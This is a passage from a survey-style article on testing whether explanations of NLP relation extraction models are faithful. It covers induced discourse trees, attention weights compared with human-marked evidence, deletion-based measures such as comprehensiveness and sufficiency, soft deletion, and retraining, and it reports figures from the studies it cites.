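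The choice of nodes also affects performance. When Nan and colleagues dropped the grammatical-path nodes and built the graph over all the words, F1 on a dataset of chemicals and diseases rose from 61.2 to 64.8. The parser had done badly on biomedical text, and a graph can't include links to words that have no node.

### Shallow trees in classification and sentence ordering

The most thorough check of induced document trees is *Evaluating Discourse in Structured Text Representations*, by Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2019). They tested Liu and Lapata's model on four classification tasks (predicting the stars in Yelp reviews, predicting votes from congressional speeches, and judging the quality of science journalism with and without control for topic) and one ordering task (telling an article's original sentence order from a shuffled one). None of the five involves extraction. They trained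 each version from four random starting points. The table gives average accuracy in percent, followed by measurements of the trees from the full model.

| Task | Full model | No document-level attention | No structured attention | Vacuous trees | Tree height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp stars | 68.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 73% | 2.0 |
| Votes | 77.8 | 81.4 | 77.3 | 38% | 2.8 |
| Writing quality | 82.7 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
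| Writing quality, topic controlled | 81.1 | 79.3 | 76.2 | 14% | 4.0 |
| Sentence order | 94.8 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 100% | 2.3 |

Document-level attention clearly helped on only one task, and the model did better without it on votes. Liu and Lapata had reported an improvement on votes, but from a single training run, and results on that small dataset vary a lot between runs.

A tree is vacuous if its root is one of the first two or last two sentences and every other sentence attaches directly to it. Such a tree gives almost no information about how the document is organized. On the topic-controlled task, Ferracane and colleagues compared the induced trees with those of an automatic discourse parser, which links sentences by relations such as background and elaboration. The parser's trees had an average height of 25, and none was vacuous. In the induced trees, 93 percent of sentences had no other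 sentence below them, compared with 57 percent in the parser's trees.

The root sentences contained strong clues to the label. In Yelp reviews, typical root words were "star", "rating" and "uuu", which one prolific reviewer used to write ratings. In the speeches they included "oppose". For writing quality without topic control they included "silicon", "valley" and "mp3", which suggests that the model had learned to recognize topics.

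The released code also had a bug. It padded shorter documents in a batch with empty positions, but the matrix-tree step did not correctly mask the scores and probabilities for those positions. The code also updated each sentence only from its possible parents, although the paper described using both parents and children. Ferracane and colleagues fixed the masking and passed information from children to parents instead. The original code gave similar results, with tree heights of 2.2 to 2.5 and 21 to 68 percent vacuous trees, so the bug does not explain why the trees are so shallow.

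A better explanation is that the model didn't need the tree. A recurrent layer had already mixed the sentences before the tree was computed, and the final step took the largest value in each dimension over all sentences, whatever their place in the tree. When Ferracane and colleagues removed the recurrent layer on the topic-controlled task, the network had to send more of its information through the tree. Tree height rose from 4.0 to 11.5 and the share of vacuous trees fell to 4 percent, but accuracy dropped to 77.8. Passing information up the tree four more times brought accuracy back to 81.7, with a height of 9.6.

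These experiments refute the claim that the trees represent discourse. They don't show whether the trees are faithful, because even a vacuous tree could be a faithful explanation. If a model predicts a vote from one sentence that begins "I rise in opposition", a tree with that sentence at the root and no other meaningful structure would describe the decision well. Testing this would require removing the root sentence and checking whether the prediction changes.

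### Does refinement give better trees?

Nan and colleagues cited these results as a reason for refinement, arguing that repeated induction produces a more informative structure than a single pass. Their extractor also has no recurrent layer across the whole document, which removes one of the bypasses. But they measured the benefit of refinement in F1 and did not report how deep the graphs were.

*Single Document Summarization as Tree Induction* (Liu, Titov and Lapata, 2019) reports tree heights for a model that selects summary sentences as roots and attaches related sentences below them. Increasing the rounds of refinement from one to three raised the average height from 2.9 to 3.7 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 3.6 to 6.2 on New York Times articles. A discourse parser's trees had heights of 8.9 and 10.6, respectively, on the same two sets of articles.

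Refinement produces deeper trees, but they barely resemble the parser's. After three rounds, 25.3 percent of the links on the first dataset and 21.6 percent on the second agreed with the parser, compared with 21.4 and 21.3 percent for a trivial chain of sentences. Liu, Titov and Lapata also asked people to judge the summaries, but did not show them the trees.

*StructSum* (Balachandran, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2020) compared an induced tree with a graph of coreference links as aids to a summarization model. Each raised the main overlap score from 35.9 to 36.7, although only 29 percent of the tree's links appeared in the coreference graph and the tree recovered only 11 percent of that graph's links. An improvement in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model needed one particular set of links. The induced trees were again shallow, with an average depth of 2.9. The paper called them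 interpretable based on examples in which the summary's content came from sentences near the root.

The task probably affects depth as well. *Unsupervised Neural Single-Document Summarization of Reviews via Learning Latent Discourse Structure* (2019) reports deeper trees than Liu and Lapata's model produced. It attributes the difference to the training task, since a rating depends on a few important sentences while its own model has to find a parent for every sentence. A relation extractor that predicts relations for many pairs of entities may also need more links than a classifier, so Ferracane and colleagues' percentages may not hold for extraction.

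### Testing which edges a prediction needs

| Study | Compared with linguistic structure? | Tested effect on accuracy? | Tested what the prediction used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One example parse | Yes | No |
| Liu and Lapata | Yes, for sentences | Yes | No |
| Ferracane and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, apart from word statistics for roots |
| Liu, Titov and Lapata | Yes | Yes | No |
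| Balachandran and colleagues | Yes, coreference and names | Yes | No, examples only |
| Nan and colleagues | No | Yes | No, one case study |

The closest thing to a test for the last column is GraphMask, which Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) developed in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* for graphs supplied to a network from outside. They keep the trained network fixed and train a small second network to predict, for each edge in each layer, whether the message along it matters. If it doesn't, a learned constant replaces the message. They train the second network to drop as many edges as possible while keeping the output nearly the same.

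They applied it to semantic role labeling, which identifies who did what to whom in a sentence and is similar to relation extraction. The model used syntax trees as its graphs. With only 4 percent of the edges left, F1 fell from 87.1 to 86.6, so a full syntax tree read as the model's explanation would have consisted almost entirely of edges the model could do without.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also found that simpler tests, which search for the smallest sufficient set of edges separately for each example, can mislead. In an artificial task, a model had to decide whether a graph had more black edges than blue ones. The search kept a single black edge, because one black edge and no blue ones still gives the answer "more black", even though the model had needed to count both colors. The search had an F1 of 28.6 against the edges that mattered, while GraphMask reached 99.4. GraphMask avoids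 this problem by learning one rule from many examples and basing each decision about an edge only on information available at that edge's layer.

Comparable tests of graphs that extractors induce themselves are hard to find. Later papers still mostly use accuracy as evidence. *GEGA* (2024), a relation extractor that builds several graphs from attention, performed much worse without its graph layer, which the paper takes as evidence that the graphs are important. *GraphER* (2024), which extracts entities and relations together, performed better when all nodes could exchange information than when only neighbors could. Letting all nodes exchange information may improve extraction, but it makes the graph's edges a poorer guide to where information traveled.

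To test Nan and colleagues' extractor on the Riddarhuset record, an engineer could replace the messages between "Riddarhuset" and "Stockholm" and record how far the score for "country: Sweden" falls. The replacement has to come after the matrix-tree step. In the two-sentence example, deleting the edge 1 → 2 before that step leaves only one possible tree, so the edge 2 → 1 rises from 0.25 to 1. The engineer then couldn't tell whether removing one edge or quadrupling the other had changed the score.

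## Comparing model explanations with human evidence

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people which sentences support a fact, then checking whether the explanation ranks the same sentences highly. This method doesn't alter the network. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted tests of faithfulness to exclude such comparisons, and a study of two relation extractors helps show why.

### Four measures against one set of labels

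In *Relation Extraction with Explanation*, Shahbazi, Fern and colleagues (2020) used distantly supervised New York Times sentences grouped by entity pair, as Lin and colleagues had done. They took the 1,950 test groups with at least one relation and labeled by hand whether each of the 6,444 sentences expresses the relation. For example, a sentence about a man's bail conditions supports the fact that Windhoek is the capital of Namibia because it mentions "Namibia's capital". Another sentence, about a billboard he put up in Windhoek to advertise his investments in Namibia, is irrelevant.

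They paired each supporting sentence with each irrelevant one from the same group for the same relation, which gave 1,097 pairs. They then used Kendall's τ to score how consistently each importance measure ranked the supporting sentence higher.

One of their models used Lin and colleagues' attention with a newer sentence encoder. The other weighted each sentence by the output of a classifier trained on extra labeled data to predict whether a sentence expresses any relation. Below, "confident" means that the model gave the correct relation a probability of at least 0.76, and "missed" means that it gave 0.25 or less.

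| Importance measure | Attention model, confident | Attention model, missed | Classifier-weighted model, confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own weights | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.19 |

If there were no ties, a τ of 0.69 means that attention put about 85 percent of the pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 58 percent for leave-one-out. But leave-one-out records real changes in the model's score, so it could disagree with people because the model uses the text differently than they do. Attention's closer agreement with people therefore doesn't show that it explains the model better.

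### What the gap can mean

The algebra of the attention model helps here. Apart from a constant, the relation's score is an average of the sentences' projections vᵢ, weighted by attention. When sentence n disappears, the softmax divides its weight among the others in proportion to their own weights, and the score falls by

αₙ (vₙ − v̄)

where v̄ is the weighted average projection of the remaining sentences. A heavily weighted sentence can therefore have a leave-one-out score of zero, or below zero, if the others support the relation just as strongly.

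Suppose that a group has two supporting sentences and an irrelevant one, with a total score of 4.5:

| Sentence | Attention weight | Projection | Score without it | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the fact plainly | 0.60 | 5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| States it less plainly | 0.35 | 4 | 4.77 | −0.27 |
| Irrelevant | 0.05 | 2 | 4.63 | −0.13 |

Attention ranks both pairs as a person would. Leave-one-out ranks the second supporting sentence below the irrelevant one, because removing it leaves more weight for the plainer statement. Both columns are accurate, but attention measures the weight a sentence receives, while leave-one-out measures how the prediction changes without it. Redundant evidence is also a problem for *Document-Level Relation Extraction with Sentences Importance Estimation and Focusing* (2022), which treats a sentence as likely evidence if removing it lowers the relation's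 probability. By that rule, the second supporting sentence would not count as evidence.

The names are also redundant, because every sentence in a group contains both of them and removing one sentence leaves them in the others. If the model decided mostly from the names, all the projections would be similar, and small incidental differences would determine the leave-one-out order. The low agreement would then correctly indicate that the model hardly used the sentences people marked.

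Shahbazi and colleagues did not test which of these causes was at work. They did, however, change what the models could learn from names.

### Better extraction, less agreement

Shahbazi and colleagues suspected that names carry enough information that a model may not need the rest of the sentence. They replaced each name with a detailed entity type. In another version, they supplied both the type and the name. The results for the attention model are below, where accuracy is the area under the precision-recall curve up to a recall of 0.4 and agreement is measured on confident correct predictions.

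| Input in place of each name | Accuracy | Agreement, attention | Agreement, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 25.1 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Type | 26.1 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Type and name | 27.4 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Replacing names with types slightly improved both accuracy and attention's agreement with human evidence. Saliency's agreement rose more, from 0.19 to 0.36. The model given both names and types was the most accurate of the three, but its attention agreement fell sharply to 0.24, the lowest of the three.

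Shahbazi and colleagues take this to confirm that removing names makes a model more explainable, possibly by forcing it to use the text. That may be right, but the model with names alone had full access to them and still reached 0.69, so names can't be the whole cause of the drop. The rows also cover different predictions, since each model is confident about a different set of relations.

They also trained the models to ignore "distractors", sentences taken from groups without the relation and altered to mention the right pair. The training penalized any distractor to which gradient times input gave much credit. In the classifier-weighted model with types, gradient times input's agreement with the human evidence rose from 0.40 to 0.49, and the agreement of the model's own weights rose from 0.28 to 0.45. The first increase is partly what the training aimed for. In the attention model with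 types, attention's agreement fell from 0.73 to 0.70. Accuracy improved in both models.

### Which words should an explanation highlight?

Agreement also depends on what people count as evidence. *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares attribution methods against a correct answer for each relation, which gives the words of the two entities a 1 and every other word a 0. On New York Times sentences, plain gradients scored 0.949 against this standard and the paper's own method scored 0.958, where 1 is perfect and random attributions score about 0.5. On a second dataset, the two methods scored 0.670 and 0.724.

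Their model had to name the relations in a sentence without being told which entities to consider, so some attention to the entities is reasonable. But the standard penalizes a method for highlighting the words that state the relation. They present one example as a success because the method highlighted place names and the word "lived", although their scoring counts "lived" as a mistake.

Other researchers regard reliance on names as a fault. *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (2022) points out that "gave birth to" still expresses parenthood if other people's names replace "Jerry" and "Mary". In *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, He, Chu and colleagues (2025) replaced names in a test set with others of the same type, and the F1 of one extractor fell from 70.8 to 44.4. They call this reliance a bias, but concede that names help when a sentence mentions several entities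 of the same type. An explanation that highlights only "Jerry" and "Mary" would score perfectly by Zhang and colleagues' standard, but by the reasoning in these two papers it would be a warning that the model relies too much on names.

DocRED's evidence is marked as whole sentences, which avoids this dispute but can't settle it, because a sentence usually contains both a name and the words around it. Other researchers have since marked individual evidence words in DocRED. People disagree even about which sentences are evidence. When Yao and colleagues had new workers annotate 100 documents, the workers' F1 against the original annotations was 88.0 for relations alone and 73.4 for relations and evidence together.

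The evidence annotations are also incomplete. Re-DocRED, a revised version of the dataset, added many missing relations, but 45 percent of the relations in its training set have no evidence sentences (Ma, Wang and Okazaki, 2023, *DREEAM*). *GLiDRE* (2025) notes that these two datasets are still the only widely used English benchmarks for document-level relations with annotated evidence.

### A head that follows coreference

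Some comparisons use linguistic annotation as the human standard, like the earlier check of attention against the heads of phrases. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 attention heads of a BERT model with no coreference training. For each attention head, they measured how often the main word of a mention attended most to the main word of an earlier mention of the same entity. The best head, in the fifth layer, did so 65 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for choosing the nearest mention and 69 percent for a simple rule-based system.

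This result is remarkable because the network had only learned to fill in missing words and judge whether one passage follows another. It shows that coreference information is present in that head's weights, but not that BERT uses the head to resolve references. Clark and colleagues call attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight has a clear meaning in the computation. But they found that over half the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to a marker that separates pieces of text, and their gradient measurements suggest that changing how much attention the marker gets would hardly affect the output.

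A model doesn't need an attention head that is good at coreference to be good at language. *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers* (2020) describes models that became better at predicting missing words without one.

In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) forced each head to give a pronoun's possible cues 1 percent or 99 percent of its attention, then measured how often the translation model preferred the right pronoun. In an English–German model, six heads stood out for their attention to the English pronoun while the model chose the German one, but only two of them affected accuracy when altered. Another head gave little attention to the antecedent, but forcing it to attend there raised accuracy by up to 2 points. One head did attend to the antecedent, and suppressing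 that link lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

Heads in newer language models can pass both tests, meaning that their attention matches a linguistic link and they affect the model's output. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, studied Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". They replaced a head's output with its output for a sentence about Mary and her *bike*, and looked for heads where this made "them" less likely. Some of these heads also attend to the people the pronoun refers to. However, the task was to predict a pronoun rather than to extract coreference groups.

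### Was the predicted evidence used?

An extractor can also be trained to return evidence sentences along with each relation. Yao and colleagues proposed this as a task for DocRED, partly for "better explainability". Their evidence predictor took an entity pair and its predicted relation, then identified the sentences that supported that relation. It reached an F1 of about 44, compared with 37 for a rule that selects every sentence mentioning either entity. Because it ran after the relation extractor, the sentences it selected could not have influenced the predicted relation.

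*Entity and Evidence Guided Relation Extraction for DocRED* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a more integrated design that also predicts the relation before selecting the evidence. BERT produces a vector h for one entity and t for the other, and the probability of relation i is σ(hᵀWᵢt + bᵢ), which includes no evidence score. A second component then selects the evidence by combining the sentence vectors, BERT's attention weights and a vector for the predicted relation. Training for both tasks changes the BERT they share, so learning about evidence may improve the relations. But once the model is trained, deleting the evidence component would not change the relations it extracts from a document.

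Xie, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EIDER*, did feed the evidence back into the decision. Their system scores a relation once on the full document and once on a short text made only of the predicted evidence sentences. It then combines the two:

P = σ(S_document + S_evidence − c)

where c is a fitted constant. Without the second score, F1 on DocRED fell from 62.5 to 61.5, so the evidence made a real but small contribution. In an article about the *Jungle Book* character King Louie, the extractor missed his link to the film when it used the full document. With only the two evidence sentences it found the link, and the combined answer was correct.

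In another of their examples, by contrast, the system correctly returned when a bank was founded, but the sentence it selected as evidence was about the founder, and the year 2007 appears in the next sentence. Given only the selected sentence, the system found no relation, so the answer must have come from the full document. A user who saw only that sentence would have neither proof of the fact nor an explanation of the output.

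Xie and colleagues also wrote three rules for finding evidence when nobody has marked any. The rules select sentences that contain both entities, or else sentences that contain other expressions for both, or else sentences that connect them through a third entity. For Riddarhuset and Sweden, the third rule would connect them through Stockholm and select sentences 1 and 4, as the annotators did. On entity pairs that have a relation, the rules reached an F1 of 77.4 against human evidence, compared with 80.3 for the trained predictor.

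These rules don't use the relation extractor, so they would return the same two sentences even if its predictions were random. High agreement with human evidence therefore can't establish that an explanation is faithful.

Ma and colleagues trained the attention itself to match the sentences that people marked as evidence. For each entity pair, their extractor multiplies the two entities' attention weights for each word, rescales the products to sum to one, and uses them to form a context vector for the relation score. A sentence's evidence score is the sum of these rescaled weights over its words. Training on human evidence raised evidence F1 from 42.8 to 52.1, but relation F1 only from 61.0 to 61.4.

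The model uses these weights in its decision, unlike the evidence in Huang and colleagues' design. But the relation score also uses the two entity vectors, which can contain information that the weights don't reflect. Another limit, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge, is that the extractor returns the same evidence for every relation between two entities. If a person founded a company and later left it, both facts would have the same explanation.

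### When agreement is worth having

Agreement with human evidence measures plausibility, which is what users need for some purposes. Someone who approves each record before it enters a database mainly wants to know whether the text supports it. DocRED's documents average eight sentences, and its facts have an average of 1.6 evidence sentences, so reliable highlights could save most of the reading. A doctor checking a field that an extractor filled in from a brain scan report has the same need. If the answer is correct, it doesn't matter to either of them whether the extractor used another sentence or a shortcut to get it.

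For this purpose, Kendall's τ is stricter than necessary on redundant text, because one supporting sentence at the top of the list is enough. When a fact needs two sentences, the explanation has to include both, so scoring only the top sentence would be too lenient.

Agreement with human evidence may also indicate a model's overall quality. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found a strong correlation between this agreement and classification accuracy in models that learn from a few examples. The correlation doesn't always hold, since among Shahbazi and colleagues' attention models without distractor training, the most accurate had the lowest agreement. Low agreement on correct answers is still a good reason to test whether a model relies on a shortcut.

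The same distinction applies to written explanations. *The Answer Lies Within* (2025) had people grade a language model's explanations of whether two sentences express the same relation. An explanation could earn three points, one for a correct and concise summary of each sentence and one for reasoning that fit the label. The raters agreed substantially, with a kappa of 0.693 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A high grade means that the explanation makes sense, but none of the three points depends on how the model reached its answer.

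A person checking records also needs to catch false relations, and these agreement scores don't measure whether explanations help with that, because Shahbazi and colleagues compared explanations only for relations that the database lists. A false relation may have no supporting sentence at all, but some sentence will still rank first. A test of whether highlights help would have to include wrong records and count how many of them people approve with and without the highlighting.

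## Deleting text to test an explanation

Since agreement with human evidence can't show what an extractor used, researchers also test explanations by deleting text. They remove either the supposed evidence or everything else, then rerun the extractor and record how its output changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Leave-one-out does this for a single word or sentence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, proposed two measures for a whole set of evidence r. Let p(y|x) be the probability the model gives its answer y when it reads the full text x. Then

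comprehensiveness = p(y|x) − p(y|x without r)

sufficiency = p(y|x) − p(y|r)

Suppose an extractor gives "country: Sweden" a probability of 0.90 for the full orchestra passage, 0.35 without the evidence sentences and 0.84 with only those sentences. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. Good evidence has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency because this is confusing. Both measures can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when deleting the supposed evidence raises the probability.

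For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and average the results. They also report results for words ranked at random. This comparison matters because deleting half a text can weaken a prediction no matter which words are deleted.

On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for the random ranking. On a fact-checking task, LIME scored 0.212, while attention scored 0.037, barely above the random ranking's 0.034. Yet in the film reviews, attention matched the words people marked better than LIME did.

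### When either sentence is enough

*Making Document-Level Information Extraction Right for the Right Reasons* (Tang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) uses brain scan reports, one of which has two sentences that each support a finding of mass effect, meaning that something such as a tumor or a bleed is displacing the brain. The first sentence describes downward displacement of the brain stem, and a later one states outright that there is mass effect. The evidence listed for the finding is one sentence or the other.

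An extractor that uses both sentences may hardly change its answer when either one is deleted. In the Riddarhuset record, by contrast, a reader needs both sentences. Suppose each extractor assigns its answer a probability of 0.90 with both sentences and 0.20 with neither. With either sentence alone, the probability might be 0.87 in the first case and 0.30 in the Riddarhuset case.

| Case | Evidence tested | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
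|---|---|---|---|
| Either sentence is enough | One sentence | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Either sentence is enough | Both sentences | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Both sentences are needed | One sentence | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both sentences are needed | Both sentences | 0.70 | 0.00 |

Comprehensiveness alone gives a low score to a sentence of the scan report that was enough by itself, and a fairly high score to a sentence about Riddarhuset that can't support the answer alone. Testing the two sentences in each example together gives identical scores for both examples, so one also has to test the sentences separately to learn whether they are alternatives or parts of one argument.

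### Adding sentences until the answer returns

Tang and colleagues wanted an extractor to return a few sentences that a doctor could check. Their procedure, called predict-select-verify, works as follows:

1. The model reads the whole document and makes its prediction.
2. An attribution method scores every word. The average absolute score of a sentence's words determines the sentence's rank.
3. The model reads the top sentence alone, then the top two, and so on, until it makes the original prediction with at least 0.8 times the original probability.

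Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.90 given the full text. The threshold is 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72. The top sentence alone gives 0.60, which is too low. The top two together give 0.78, so the procedure stops and returns those two sentences, with a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12.

Like attention weights, the absolute values do not show the direction of an effect, so the procedure may also return a sentence that counts against the answer.

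### Results on brain scans and DocRED

The scan experiment was small. Tang and colleagues trained on 327 reports, with labels that doctors had assigned from the images, not the text. For testing, four radiology residents labeled findings in other reports and highlighted the supporting sentences. Each finding had fewer than 70 test reports.

The researchers then trained a second version of the model with evidence supervision. For a tenth of the training data, they rewarded attention to the evidence sentences and trained the model to be uncertain when those sentences were missing. Nobody had marked evidence in the training reports, so a keyword system picked the sentences. In the table, precision is the share of returned sentences that the residents also marked. The table also includes a second finding, contrast enhancement.

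| Finding and system | Evidence precision | Sentences returned | F1 for the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass effect, whole report as evidence | 16.5 | 10.1 | 42.1 |
| Mass effect, no evidence supervision | 16.5 | 2.84 | 42.1 |
| Mass effect, evidence supervision | 77.8 | 1.51 | 60.0 |
| Mass effect, keyword rules | 84.8 | 1.46 | 11.8 |
| Contrast enhancement, no evidence supervision | 33.5 | 2.84 | 60.9 |
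| Contrast enhancement, evidence supervision | 71.7 | 1.50 | 87.2 |
| Contrast enhancement, keyword rules | 87.1 | 1.67 | 56.5 |

Without supervision, the sentences returned for mass effect were no more precise than the entire report. They still passed the 0.8 test, so the model could reproduce its answers from sentences that doctors mostly considered irrelevant. Supervision made the evidence much more precise and improved the predictions. The rules gave slightly more precise evidence but were poor at identifying mass effect, which reports often describe without naming.

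Supervision changed the model but not the attribution method, so the gain in precision suggests that the new model relied more on the sentences doctors would use. The gain doesn't show that attribution became better at explaining a given model.

On DocRED, Tang and colleagues turned relation extraction into a classification task. The model reads two entity names followed by the document, and chooses one of 96 relations or "none". Evidence supervision raised evidence F1 from 67.2 to 73.1, while accuracy barely changed, from 83.0 to 82.7 percent. The supervised model returned an average of 1.65 evidence sentences, close to the annotators' 1.59.

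A separate model, trained on only the two names, reached 66.4 percent accuracy. This matters for the sufficiency test because the names stay in the input no matter how many sentences are deleted. If "Riddarhuset" and "Sweden" were enough for the extractor to predict the relation "country", the top-ranked sentence would pass the test regardless of its content. Running the extractor on the names alone would be a simple way to check this. The 66.4 percent doesn't show how the extractor would perform, since the separate model was trained on names alone.

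### Sufficient evidence may not be necessary

Tang and colleagues call their evidence "faithful by our definition", meaning that attribution ranks the sentences highly and the model reproduces its prediction from them. They add that the sets are small, which makes the test harder to pass by chance. On DocRED, a rival method that picked the two sentences with the highest individual probabilities often failed to reproduce the full model's prediction. Accuracy was 73.9 percent on its selections, compared with 83.0 percent on the full text.

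This is good evidence that the returned sentences are sufficient for the prediction, but it doesn't establish that they are necessary. In the report with two signs of mass effect, the procedure could return the first sentence and stop, even if the prediction on the full text had depended mostly on the second. Deleting the returned sentences and keeping the rest would test whether they are necessary, but Tang and colleagues did not report doing this.

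The 0.8 threshold can also make the procedure return too many sentences. In an article about the French historian Boulainvilliers, the first two sentences it selected were the two that annotators had marked. The model's confidence with only those two was below the threshold, so the procedure kept adding sentences and returned six. About a quarter of the errors the researchers sampled were very long selections. Selections were about one sentence longer on average when the predicted relation was wrong, so a long selection may be a useful warning to whoever checks the record.

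### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

A model trained on complete documents has rarely processed one with half its words missing. When its confidence drops after a deletion, the cause may be the lost information or the text's unlikeness to the training documents. Lyu and colleagues consider this problem more serious for language than for images, because removing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, while removing a pixel barely changes a picture.

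Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this version of the objection was too weak. They argued that, for a given trained model, the deletion undoubtedly caused the drop. They questioned what the size of the drop reflects.

To test how much a word matters to a model that classifies single words as positive or negative, one can replace the word with a blank marker and compare the two predictions. But if the model never saw the blank marker in training, its response to the marker depends largely on chance factors, such as the random numbers from which training began. The measured importance of "wonderful" would then depend partly on chance, while users expect it to reflect what the model learned about the word.

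In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately exploited the same weakness. They trained a detector to recognize whether an input was an original text, only the highlighted words, or the text with those words removed. Their system passed original texts to the ordinary model. It returned full confidence in the answer when given only the highlighted words, and zero confidence when they were removed.

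On film reviews, adding the detector raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or highlights for ordinary reviews. Randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with the detector, while the best real method scored 0.38 without it. The experiment shows that a high score can depend entirely on how a system treats inputs that no user would submit, although nobody would build an extractor this way by accident.

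Tang and colleagues deleted whole sentences, which leaves the remaining ones grammatical. This probably makes the shortened text less unusual for the model, but a one-sentence scan report is still unlike the reports of about twelve sentences that it learned from. If a remaining sentence begins "The orchestra", the deletion may also have removed the name the extractor needs to identify which orchestra is meant.

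Training a model on shortened texts makes such texts more familiar to it. When Hase and colleagues trained models this way, accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, but comprehensiveness fell by up to 24 points on a 100-point scale. Much of a high comprehensiveness score can therefore come from how a model without this training reacts to missing text.

### Soft deletion

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes soft deletion, which randomly sets some of the numbers in each word's vector to zero instead of removing the whole word. If a word has an importance of 0.8, each of its numbers has an 80 percent chance of being set to zero in the comprehensiveness test and a 20 percent chance in the sufficiency test. Soft deletion therefore uses the full range of importance scores, while ordinary deletion treats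 all the selected words alike.

To compare the measures, they counted how often each one scored a real explanation better than a random one. For comprehensiveness, the share rose from 0.394 with ordinary deletion to 0.529 with soft deletion. For sufficiency, it rose from 0.349 to 0.462. These figures are still low, since choosing at random would give 0.5 if there were no ties. The comparison also assumes that the real explanations were more faithful than the random ones, which the measures are supposed to help establish.

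Soft deletion has since become common. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) use it instead of complete deletion in their software toolkit, *EvalxNLP*, because they consider it more accurate. *Noiser* (2025) adds the two soft scores together to rank explanations of large language models.

### Controlling how much text remains

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) identified a flaw in the version of soft deletion for generative models. In the sufficiency test, a word's importance score is also its chance of remaining in the input. An explanation with higher scores overall therefore leaves more text in the input, which makes the original output easier to reproduce.

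In a test of a Llama model on film reviews, explanations based on random scores contained 80 words on average, while those from the usual gradient methods contained about 20. The random scores had a sufficiency score of 0.132, on a version of the measure where higher is better. Six of the seven real methods scored lower, including integrated gradients at 0.089.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of words, π:

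(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words and sᵢ is the score of word i. Suppose three words have scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, so that the expected share of words kept is 42 percent. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the expected share rises to 60 percent. The ranking of the words by score stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

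With this correction, random scores came last in sufficiency for both the Llama and the Mistral model. But in comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. The real methods did better than random scores only when π was above about a half. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

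The correction makes the comparison between explanations fairer, but the model still processes words whose vectors have been set to zero. An engineer comparing evidence from two extractors should also control for the length of the evidence, because an extractor that returns five sentences can pass a sufficiency test more easily than one that returns two.

### Retraining after deletion

Another remedy is to delete the supposedly important words from both the training and test data and then train a new model, so that the shortened texts are no longer unfamiliar to it. If this model performs worse than one trained with random words deleted, the explanation must have identified useful information.

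Redundancy also causes problems for this test. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model might rely only on "great", and a faithful explanation would identify that word. But a new model trained with "great" masked can learn to use "liked" and perform just as well, which makes the explanation look worthless.

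Their solution is to repeat the process in rounds. They mask the top tenth of the words, retrain the model, compute a new explanation and mask the next tenth, so "liked" is masked in a later round. On the diabetes task from the attention dispute, gradients beat random deletion only when the process was repeated this way. Across eight datasets and two kinds of model, no method was consistently the most faithful. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and its results rarely justified the difference.

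Lyu et al. and Hsia et al. both object that retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. The test can show that certain words carry information about the label, but the original extractor may have used that information differently. The test also gives one result for a whole dataset, so it can't assess the evidence for a single record. Madsen et al. add that the test would be difficult to apply to large language models because it requires so much training.

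### Planting a shortcut

All these tests would be easier to interpret if we knew in advance which words the model relied on. So in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted a shortcut in the training data. They copied some of the examples, inserted two tokens that appeared nowhere in the original texts, and labelled the copies to match the tokens. The copies made the training set 20 percent larger.

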